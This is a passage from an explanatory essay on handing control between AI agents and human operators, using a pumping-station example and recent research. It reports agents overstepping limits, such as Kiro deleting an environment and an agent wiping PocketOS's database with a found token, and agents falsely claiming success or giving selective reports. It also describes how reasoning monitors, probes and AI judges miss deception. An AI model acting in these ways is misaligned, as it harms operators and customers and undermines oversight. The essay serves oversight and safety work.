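| Pressure in pipe A | A pressure gauge on the pipe | A few seconds | High pressure, or a timestamp that has stopped |
| Speed cap | The setting stored in the motor drive | Since the drive's last restart | A cap above 70 per cent |
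| Valve B | The contractor's view of the stem, and the flow meter in pipe B | Since the last work on the valve | An open job blocks any speed above the cap, but not the takeover |
| Queued commands | The queue in the plant's control system | After the AI system stops adding to it | A command the operator has not reviewed |
| Control authority | The authority number recorded in the drive | After the operator registers a new number | The drive still accepts the AI system's number |

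The limit of 0.2 metres is about three times the typical error when comparing two gauges that are each accurate to 0.05 metres. If the gauges differ by more, the update can wait, and the AI system should hold the pump steady while somebody checks the tank.

The operator writes down the gauge readings before opening the AI system's summary, so that the summary doesn't influence them. The level and speed match the summary. The flow meter in pipe B reads zero, so the operator phones the contractor, who explains that the coupling is loose. The operator reads this back as "valve B shut, coupling loose, cap stays at 70", then corrects the log and cancels the command scheduled for 22:00, planning to decide about it later.

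Next, the operator registers a new authority number with the drive and lowers the speed from 60 to 58 per cent. A small fall in the measured flow confirms that the operator's commands reach the pump. When software runs this kind of test after its own action, engineers call it a postcondition check. The AI system stays available to advise until 18:00, much as an outgoing air traffic controller stays for the final review.

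The contractor still has to finish work on the valve. If the job runs past the end of the contractor's shift, a replacement adds a lock to the breaker before the contractor removes theirs, and the permit stays open with a note about the coupling. The day operator tells the night operator about the coupling directly, and the night operator repeats it back. Once somebody has tightened the coupling, a technician inspects it with the contractor and the operator commands the valve to open. The stem should move, and if the two pipes are alike, about half of the pump's flow should appear in pipe B. The operator closes the permit and lifts the cap only after these checks succeed.

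If the server had crashed instead, the operator would have received no summary. The operator could still confirm everything in the table, because none of that evidence comes from the AI system. The main loss would be the AI system's plan and its reasons, which the operator would have to reconstruct from the log.

### When checks are slow, copied or faked

Going through the whole table might take ten minutes, which is too long if pipe A bursts. In that case the operator should take control and stop the pump before doing the checks. By day the tank holds about two hours of water, and stopping the pump is reasonable in almost any state the station could be in. Where no action is safe in every likely state, staff need most of the evidence ready before an emergency. The FAA tells controllers to record status information as soon as they can, so that a relief does not depend on memory. Companies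 should also be sceptical of claims that there is no time for checks. At Texas City, a supervisor cut short the alarm tests for a start-up that managers later decided could not go ahead.

A second checker may copy the first. Suppose each person misses a wrongly set valve 5 per cent of the time. If they work independently, both will miss it 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second person copies the first half the time, both will miss it about 2.6 per cent of the time, which is about ten times the rate for independent checks and about half the rate for one person alone. Companies can reduce copying by hiding the first result and having the second person check later. Using different evidence also helps, because two people who look at the same faulty valve light will make the same mistake even if neither copies the other.

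People can also fill in forms without doing the checks, like the supervisor at Texas City who initialled alarm tests that had not taken place. An entry is harder to invent if the form requires a number instead of a tick. The number should come from somewhere the person has to visit, such as a dial on the pump, so that they can't copy it from the control-room screen. An inspector can later compare it with the plant's stored data. Shorter forms also help, and Wilkinson and Lardner warn that unnecessary information makes staff take a handoff system less seriously. But if staff regularly invent entries because they have no time for the checks during the shift, redesigning the form will not help much, and managers have to provide more time or require fewer checks.

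## What happens when AI agents do not check the state?

AI agents can also act on incorrect information about a system's state, or report unfinished work as complete. In two widely reported incidents, agents with broad permissions interrupted a service or deleted a company's data. Both incidents involved cloud and business systems, not physical plant. An agent at a water works could make similar mistakes with similar permissions, and restoring a backup would not repair physical damage such as a burst pipe.

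### Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, in which Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

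An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters, but the company disputes the cause. It blames "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to the newspaper, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and no second person had to approve the changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use.

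The two explanations are compatible, because the access settings allowed the deletion and Kiro chose to carry it out. A careless engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but Kiro may still have made a poor decision. Neither side has said whether Kiro checked what depended on the environment, so the incident is better evidence about permissions and review than about agents failing to check the state.

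The Financial Times also reported a second incident, which involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. The evidence for this incident comes from unnamed employees, and Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

### PocketOS, April 2026

More is known about the second case because the customer, PocketOS, published a detailed account. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's version of events.

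The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed both. The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers arriving at their counters.

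Railway does not dispute the command. Abdelwahab reproduces it on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS later got its data back. It also quotes Railway's explanation that people who deleted a volume from the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

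When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model that explains an earlier action is writing new text, which may not describe what produced the action. The guess is consistent with the command, but only the command and the deletion are confirmed, not the agent's reason for them.

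Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model, and argues that written instructions cannot be the only protection against a destructive command. One of the rules the agent quoted back to him supports this, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but did not mention storage volumes. A token that worked only for web addresses would have stopped the deletion however the agent read the rule.

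The agent could have avoided the mistake by looking up which environments used the volume before deleting it. At the pumping station, an agent testing new settings on a simulated pump could make the same error if the simulator and the real motor drive had similar names. The equivalent check would be to read the drive's identity and current speed before sending a command. Railway's remedy, a 48-hour delay, suits the deletion of data but would be less useful at the station, because a command to slow a pump is worthless if it takes effect two days late.

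### False success

False success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the system shows otherwise, can go unnoticed for much longer than a deleted database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either.

Advani analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The runs used eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compared the final state of the system with the state the task required. Advani then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, such as "successfully" or "unable". Human reviewers agreed with the sorting in 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200.

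| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

Across the airline and retail tasks combined, about one run in ten ended with a false claim of success. These false claims made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking that it had.

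In the telecoms tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may have suppressed false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks had this feature and it produced just 15 false successes.

A second data set gave a much higher figure. It covered 1,879 failed runs of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in which agents had recorded a verdict on their own work. In 75.8 per cent of these runs, the agent had recorded "success". The runs used old models such as GPT-4o, and the data set excluded agents that never recorded a verdict and designs that always recorded success, so the figure is a poor guide to how current agents behave.

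Companies often have a second AI model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well five such judges could tell false successes from real ones. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task requirements. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple program that weighed words and phrases scored 0.83. Reviewers who checked the tenth of runs rated most suspicious would find 72 per cent of the false successes using the program's ratings and 13 per cent using the best judge's.

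The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But half of the program's warnings were false alarms, and both methods examine the transcript without querying the system. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's account directly against the system.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out, such as an obstacle that blocked part of its work. At a handoff, an omission can be harder to catch than a false statement, because the new controller has no specific claim to check.

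### Checking the result of an action

Agents can guard against false reports with postcondition checks, which means checking the system itself for the intended result of an action. For example, after commanding valve B to open, an agent at the pumping station could check for a flow of at least 0.10 cubic metres a second in pipe B within two minutes. It would report that the valve was open only after the flow meter showed this flow.

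What the agent checks matters more than the fact that it checks. If the postcondition had been "the position switch reads open", the valve with the loose coupling described earlier would have passed. The agent has to wait for the flow to build up, because an immediate check would report a failure that had not occurred. It also has to confirm that the pump is running, because with the pump off there would be no flow even through an open valve.

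*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) measured how much such checks help by testing three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, on six kinds of simulated work. Each comparison used two runs with the same model, task, starting state and fault, which differed only in what the software tools let the agent see or do. In the part on verification, the tools sometimes reported success when the required change had not happened, or failure when it had. In one run of each pair, the agent could check the outcome against authoritative evidence.

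Over 144 pairs, the checks reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek, 35.4 for Qwen and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose final reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. In a separate test of 27 pairs, the tools overstated how much of a partly complete job was done, and the checks improved the final claims by 51.9 points (interval 25.9 to 77.8).

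Wang introduced the false reports on purpose, so these figures measure how much a check helps when a tool gives a wrong answer, not how often tools give one. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol does not justify leaving the check out of a plant, because even if a cautious agent avoids claiming that valve B is open, the operator still needs to know whether it is.

### When one agent takes over from another

An agent may take over a task because the previous agent has run out of time, crashed or reached the limit of its ability. The new agent inherits whatever the previous one changed. If it lacks the previous agent's history, it has to use the state of the system to work out what happened.

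KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the cost of handoffs between AI agents in software repair. They started an agent on each of 75 programming tasks and interrupted it at fixed moments, such as just after its first edit or test result, which produced 181 handoff points. At each point, a successor received the same half-finished code with either no history, a full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings. Three fairly small models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Devstral families, acted as successors in 2,172 takeovers.

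The full log cut the median number of steps by 57 to 59 per cent, and the two kinds of notes cut it by 20 to 46 per cent. When Qwen took over from Qwen, for example, the median fell from 99 steps to 41 with the log and 55 with the structured notes. The opening prompt was about 87,000 characters long with the log, compared with 10,000 with the notes.

History helped less with solving the task. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, while notes clearly raised it only for Devstral, the successor that did worst without them. KC and Budathoki also found small losses with notes in some of Gemma's unfinished tasks, and warn that notes can omit crucial evidence or lead a successor to trust the first agent too much. The successors in their study could repeat a test harmlessly, but repeating a step in a plant may empty a tank or start a motor twice.

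*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where repeating a step does harm. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and the agent hands over the task after paying. A successor that starts again will pay twice, and one that sees the payment and declares the task complete will never send the receipt.

The method has three steps. First, before the successor proposes anything, software uses the request and the system's receipts to list what is done and what remains to be done. The successor then submits a plan for all the remaining work, and the software rejects it if it repeats a completed action or omits one that remains. Finally, the plan runs on the live system, and the task counts as complete only when live receipts confirm every item. The software checks the whole plan before it runs because checking each action separately cannot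 detect a missing action.

Deng and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments, where GPT-5.4-mini, a cheap model, started tasks and GPT-5.5 took over. An ordinary takeover succeeded in 58.9 per cent of tasks. The full method succeeded in 70.8 per cent, at a little over half the cost. GPT-5.5 working alone from the start succeeded in 69.6 per cent.

The method's weak point is the list, which in an audit omitted six of the 68 changes that the tasks still required. Later checks blocked four of those six cases, and the other two ended in false success. The method also cannot undo a live action. If one fails halfway, the software stops and makes a new list from the state the system has reached.

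An agent may not follow a checklist even when it is accurate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a purchasing project whose steps had to be done once each, in order. When a user mentioned a finished step again, agents sometimes repeated it, even with an accurate checklist that marked it as done. One large Qwen model completed 38 per cent of projects correctly with only the conversation and 55 per cent with the checklist. Explicit instructions at each turn raised this to 84 per cent, and software that refused forbidden steps raised it to 98 per cent.

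The model did not reason before each reply in those tests, and the differences shrank when it did. Enforcement also did harm in another test, where the software had to judge from free text whether an action was due and was sometimes wrong. Enforcement therefore suits rules that software can check reliably, such as a 70 per cent speed cap.

### Records that no longer match the world

Software that shortens or repairs an agent's history before a handoff may remove the agent's mistakes so that they do not confuse its successor. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mistake is still in the system. They froze 319 planning tasks after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue with different versions of the history. They measured the share of the next few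 entries, usually three, that the successor got right.

With the original history, successors scored 50 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the first agent entering the correct value, the score fell to 44 per cent. When they kept the error and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the score rose to 66 per cent. A note of the same length with no useful content made almost no difference.

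Besides being honest, the note came from the user and made clear that work remained, which could explain some of its advantage over the rewrite. The comparison between the original and rewritten histories is more relevant to software that cleans up records, and results were worse with the rewritten history.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They varied whether the receipt reported success or failure, and separately whether the change was really there. The table gives the share of tasks that the same two successors completed, over 1,040 runs:

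| Receipt | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

Successors did better when the receipt was true. They did especially badly after a false report of success, presumably because they built on a change that did not exist. A false report of failure led to duplicates. In the tasks where the change was a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry a second time in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the receipt truthfully reported success. The failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, which may explain part of the difference.

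These results favour correcting a plant's log by adding to it. If the log at the pumping station records valve B as open, the operator should leave that entry and write below it that the valve is shut, that the coupling is loose, and that the "open" reading came from the motor's switches. An operator or agent who takes over later can then see what is true and which decisions someone may have based on the error.

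### Retrying after an outage

A lost connection can leave an agent with no receipt at all. Suppose the agent at the pumping station orders 20 drums of chlorine and the network fails before a reply arrives. The supplier may have recorded the order, or may never have received it:

| What happened before the failure | If the agent orders again | If the agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier recorded the order | 40 drums arrive | 20 drums arrive |
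| The order was lost | 20 drums arrive | No drums arrive |

The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, but the right action is different. Wang points out that better reasoning cannot solve this, because the agent cannot see the information it needs. It could ask the supplier whether the order exists, if the supplier's system allows that. Otherwise, the supplier's system has to make it safe to order again.

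A unique request number lets an agent retry an order without duplicating it. The agent creates a number for the order, say 7F3A, and saves it before the first attempt. It then sends the same number with every retry. The supplier's system keeps a record of the numbers it has processed. If 7F3A is new, the system records the order. If it has already processed 7F3A, it returns the original confirmation and adds nothing. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

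This protection can fail in several ways. If the agent crashes and its successor creates a new number for the same order, the supplier will treat it as a second order, so the number has to be part of the handoff. The supplier must also save the number and the order in a single step, because a crash between the two could lose the order or allow a duplicate. And if the supplier deletes old numbers after a day, a retry on the second day will go through as a new order.

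In 72 of Wang's paired runs, the system made a change and then lost the reply. In these runs, tools with protection against duplicates lowered the duplicate rate by 56.9 percentage points (interval 37.5 to 76.4). The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. When Wang repeated the test on a real database, the weaker tools produced nine duplicates and the protected ones produced none.

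Some plant commands are safe to repeat. "Set the pump to 65 per cent" has the same result however often it arrives, whereas each repeat of "raise the speed by 5 points" raises the speed further. But even a command that is safe to repeat may be wrong by the time the network recovers. If the operator has since slowed the pump because of a leak, a retry of "set to 65" would speed it up again. A request number would not prevent this if the first attempt had never arrived. The authority numbers described earlier would prevent it, because they show that the agent no longer has control.

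An agent that is still in control can guard against changes in the plant by attaching a condition to its command, such as "set to 65 only if the speed is still 55". In a version of this in Wang's trial, tools rejected actions based on outdated information or on permissions that had since changed. This reduced unsafe changes by 50 points (interval 30.6 to 68.1).

Simultaneous retries can also overload a recovering service, as they did at AWS when its leases expired. Agents can avoid this by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay.

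### When people approve what an AI system proposes

People can make the same mistake when they act on an AI system's advice without checking the state themselves. In March 2026, Amazon described an outage of its shopping site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Press reports had suggested that AI-written code caused several Amazon outages. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and the cause in the one case was "unrelated to AI".

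That last claim is hard to reconcile with the company's own description. The engineer made the error, and Amazon's systems let it spread further than it should have, but the bad advice came from the tool. Both the tool and the engineer relied on a wiki that was out of date. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

Software patches pose a similar problem if AI finds security flaws faster than staff can study the fixes. Suppose an AI system discovers a flaw in the pumping station's motor drive and prepares a patch. The operator sees a description of the flaw and a button to approve the fix. The description may be accurate but omit that the patch restarts the drive, which resets the speed cap from 70 per cent to its factory value of 100. The restart might also erase the record of who has control.

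To judge the patch, the operator needs to know what it will do to this particular station. The request for approval should list the devices that will restart, the settings that may change, the work in progress that depends on them, and how to restore the old version. A second reviewer adds little if they read the same incomplete description. Delay is also risky because attackers may exploit the flaw while staff investigate, so a company might cut off outside access to the drive until it can install the patch safely.

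If a pump fails soon after a patch, the timing is a reason to suspect the patch but does not prove that it caused the failure. Engineers can test this by restoring the old version on one drive to see whether the fault disappears, then reinstalling the patch to see whether it returns. They learn more if they patched the stations one at a time, because they can compare patched stations with unpatched ones. An operator who approves the patch for all thirteen stations at once loses that comparison and may lose the speed cap at every station.

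## How much of an AI system's internal state can be seen?

Checking the plant can establish that valve B is shut, but not what the AI system running the pump will do next. That also depends on the AI system's internal state, which has six main parts in an agent built on a language model:

| Part | What it is | Can someone save it? | Can a person read it? | Can it pass to the next controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
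| Weights | The billions of numbers fixed by training | Yes, with the model file | No | Only by running the same model |
| Activations | The numbers the network computes as it processes its input | Yes, with access to the running model | Partly, with special tools | Only to a copy of the same model |
| Working context | The instructions, readings and earlier messages the model is working from | Yes | Yes, though it may be very long | Yes, to a person or another model |
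| Compressed summaries | Shorter text that replaces older context | Yes | Yes, but not what they leave out | Yes |
| Stored memory | Notes and records the agent can look up | Yes | Yes, if stored as text | Yes, along with any errors |
| Unfinished tool calls | Commands sent, queued or scheduled but not yet confirmed | Yes, if software logs them | Yes | Yes, or the operator can cancel them |

Even a perfect copy of all six parts would not always determine the system's next action. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a copy restarted from the same state may pick a different pump speed than the original. A narrow AI system that outputs one number and stores nothing between commands is easier to examine. An engineer with the model file can calculate its response to any set of readings, though there are far too many possible sets to test them all.

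Compressed summaries can lose information that an agent needs. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, on household tasks in a text simulation. The model succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, but in only 22.0 per cent when software kept just the instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the agent's plan as well did not help (20.7 per cent). The surviving records are too sparse to calculate the uncertainty, but the drop from full history is large. An agent that inherits only a plan may not know which steps are finished or what has already failed.

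### Two controllers with the same output

Suppose it is 14:00 at the pumping station, valve B is still shut for repair, and all the water goes through pipe A. Either of two AI controllers could be running the pump. Both would have sent the same commands all day and would now set the pump to 60 per cent of full speed. Controller 1 will keep it at that speed. Controller 2 has wrongly recorded valve B as open and plans to shut valve A in ten minutes for a test, which would leave the pump pushing against two shut valves.

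An operator with perfect instruments would see the same tank level, pressure, flow and valve positions in both cases, because the instruments measure the state of the plant but not the controller's plan. The logs of past commands are also identical. The operator can therefore know the full state of the plant at 14:00 and still wrongly predict what happens at 14:10.

Whether anyone could discover the plan depends on where it is. If Controller 2 has queued the command or written a note in its context, the operator can find it. If the plan exists only in the activations, finding it takes special tools. There may also be no plan yet, only a tendency to shut valve A when a certain reading arrives. Engineers could discover this by testing a copy of the controller on simulated readings, but only if they tried the right ones.

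Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to predict an agent's future moves from its activations. The agent ran on the small open model gpt-oss-20b and had to cross a grid of squares. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing, so the activations contain some information about later moves. But if Controller 2 makes a decision every two minutes, shutting the valve will be its fifth, and 7 per cent accuracy is too low for an operator to rely on.

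Correctly predicting a model's outputs does not prove that the model had a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is easy to predict even though the model plans nothing. Predictions based on a model's usual behavior are still useful to an operator during routine operation, but they may fail when the plant enters an unusual state.

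### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If Controller 2 wrote that valve B was open and that it could therefore shut valve A, an operator reading along would see the plan and the mistake. This works only if the written reasoning influences the action and includes the real reasons for it.

There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning contributes to its actions when it has something to work out. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models to move files, some of which were locked. Messages reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether it was now on or off, so the model had to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8 per cent of its attempted moves and deletions broke the rule against touching locked files. When it reasoned first, about 2 per cent did. The researchers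 also replaced the model's reasoning with text written for a history in which one lock was different, and the model acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it.

The same experiments suggest that relying on old reasoning after a handoff is risky. In 75 cases, the agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21. Likewise, an AI system's notes about valve B may mislead its successor if the valve's state has changed since they were written.

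A model's written reasoning can also lag behind its decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A supervisor who waits for the written conclusion therefore loses some of the possible warning time.

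To test whether a model's reasoning includes the real causes of its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that open-weight models acknowledged such hints 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in the reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6 per cent of the time. An operator who sees only the final answer may therefore miss a cause that the reasoning mentions.

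Some reasoning sounds sensible but leads away from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to source documents they are inclined to reject. GPT-4o's most common failure was to reason only about the document's structure and then depart from the document. Claude more often argued that the document was misinformation, which looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction. The conclusion may also contradict the reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that an agent in a poker simulator misapplied its own stated rule in 13.9 per cent of decisions, and in 6.8 per cent when told to apply the rule mechanically.

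*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. This is compatible with the hint results, because a text can fully justify an answer and still omit what led the model to choose it.

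A system's reasoning text may not be available to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found separate reasoning text in only 11.5 per cent of them. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that users were getting summaries. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that future models may do more of their reasoning in activations, where there would be no text to read.

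### Probes

A probe is a small statistical model that looks for a pattern in a larger model's activations. Researchers label many examples, such as honest and false reports, and train the probe to tell them apart.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a probe to detect false success. They ran three open models of 8 to 14 billion weights on ordinary tasks and on tasks they had made impossible, for example by breaking the file reader or supplying an irrelevant document. They counted a run as faithful if the agent admitted the problem and unfaithful if it delivered a polished summary anyway. Of the 3,210 runs they kept, 940 were unfaithful.

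At each step *t*, the software records the activations from one layer of the network, at the last token of the model's input. It then calculates a risk between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk}_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z_t+b)}},\qquad z_t=[\,h_1;\ \bar{h};\ h_t\,]$$

The list *z<sub>t</sub>* joins three sets of activations: *h<sub>1</sub>* from the first step, when the agent read the task; *h̄*, an average over the previous two or three steps that gives more weight to recent ones; and *h<sub>t</sub>* from the current step. Training sets the numbers *w* and *b*. The calculation takes less than a millisecond once the activations are available, so it can run at every step.

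In tests on new tasks of the same kinds, the probe scored a random unfaithful run as riskier than a random faithful one 91 to 93 per cent of the time. AI judges that read the transcripts did so 84 per cent of the time at best, though both judges were old models. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 83 to 88 per cent of the unfaithful runs, and 73 to 78 per cent of its warnings were correct.

The warnings would be much less reliable in a plant where false reports are rare. Because 29 per cent of the runs were unfaithful, the figures imply that the probe also flagged roughly 12 per cent of the faithful ones. If 10 of every 1,000 reports were false, the probe would catch eight or nine of them and raise nearly 120 false alarms.

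Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. When the probe's risk estimate passed 0.5, software interrupted the agent and told it to check its evidence. With the original prompt, which urged the agent not to give up, the interruptions cut false reports from 80.9 to 19.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9 to 18.4 per cent for Gemma 3. A simpler measure, an instruction to report failures honestly, cut the rates to 33.1 and 37.7 per cent by itself. With both, the rates fell to 9.8 and 14.0 per cent. The test used only impossible tasks, so it did not measure how often an interruption would make an agent withdraw a true report of success.

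The probe missed one failure and flagged another without preventing it. In the first, an agent was asked to name an ingredient from a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe put the risk at 0.0004. In the second, the risk stayed around 0.9 through repeated corrections, but the agent still used a different document from the one requested and reported success. A plant would need to decide in advance who takes control when a warning persists.

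A probe may also fail on types of work missing from its training data. When the researchers left out web research, the probe for Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on it. A small set of labelled examples raised its score to 0.84. Each model needs its own probe, and the method requires access to the model's activations, which a company using a closed model over the internet normally lacks.

To get around the access problem, *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through a different, open model and applied probes to that model's activations. This can find signs of falsification in a transcript, but it does not read the internal state of the agent that acted. The probe's ranking score was 0.979 out of 1, but at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of ordinary turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs. At a threshold that gave 1 per cent false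 alarms, it caught 18.9 per cent. An AI system that acts every five minutes takes 288 turns a day, so a 2 per cent rate would mean about six false alarms daily.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the writing style changed, but that training on more varied styles largely fixed this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that companies should match probes to the kinds of deception they are worried about.

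Even an accurate probe can't show whether the model will use the information the probe finds in its activations. In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the agent's activations often represented the situation better than its moves reflected it, and editing the activations had little effect on the move it chose. A probe might therefore correctly show that Controller 2's activations represent valve B as shut, and Controller 2 might still shut valve A.

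### Models' reports about themselves

The simplest method is to ask Controller 2 what it intends to do. It will often give a useful answer, especially if the plan is written in its context. It is less clear whether a model can report on activations it has not put into words.

Researchers test whether a model can report its own internal state by adding a pattern of activations associated with some concept and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false positives. A report of something unusual was therefore good evidence of a change, though the lack of a report was very weak evidence that nothing had changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that Qwen and Llama models often detected a change but named the wrong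 concept. They may notice that something is odd without being able to read their own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes better results from models trained specifically to report such changes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evidence from other tests is mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some access to information about itself that the records did not contain. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' word probabilities.

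Models also report false things about themselves. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B reported having four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant answers. Two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), GPT-4o estimated that ten-minute tasks had taken 30 seconds. An operator who needs to know when a valve command went out should check the log's timestamp instead of asking the AI system.

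AI agents' reports of completed work are also selective. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the final report mentioned about one action in eleven. This need not be a fault, since any summary omits things. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it did. The study could not measure how many claims were false, because its automated judge accepted 37 of 63 claims that a person checking the same logs rejected.

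### Designs that do not depend on internals

None of these methods would reliably reveal Controller 2's plan. Engineers can instead restrict what the plan could do to the plant.

The station could require the AI system to declare its next steps and have software block any undeclared command. If Controller 2 declared at 14:00 that it would shut valve A at 14:10, the operator would have ten minutes to object.

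The blocking matters because agents often depart from their declared plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on four sets of tasks, using software that let the agents deviate. Depending on the model and tasks, 12 to 68 per cent of runs completed the declared steps in order. For plans of more than ten steps, the share never exceeded 33 per cent. Software that enforced the plan's structure raised success from 48 to 92 per cent in a household simulation, but only from 36 to 44 per cent in software repair. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, found that agents departed from their plans less when reminded of them periodically, but that they performed worse with a poor plan than with none.

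An honest declaration can still be wrong. If the operator also believed that valve B was open, Controller 2's plan would look like a routine test. Plans also have to change when conditions at the plant change. Software that blocks every departure from the declared plan could stop a sensible response to a burst pipe, but if the AI system can revise its plan at will, the declaration guarantees little.

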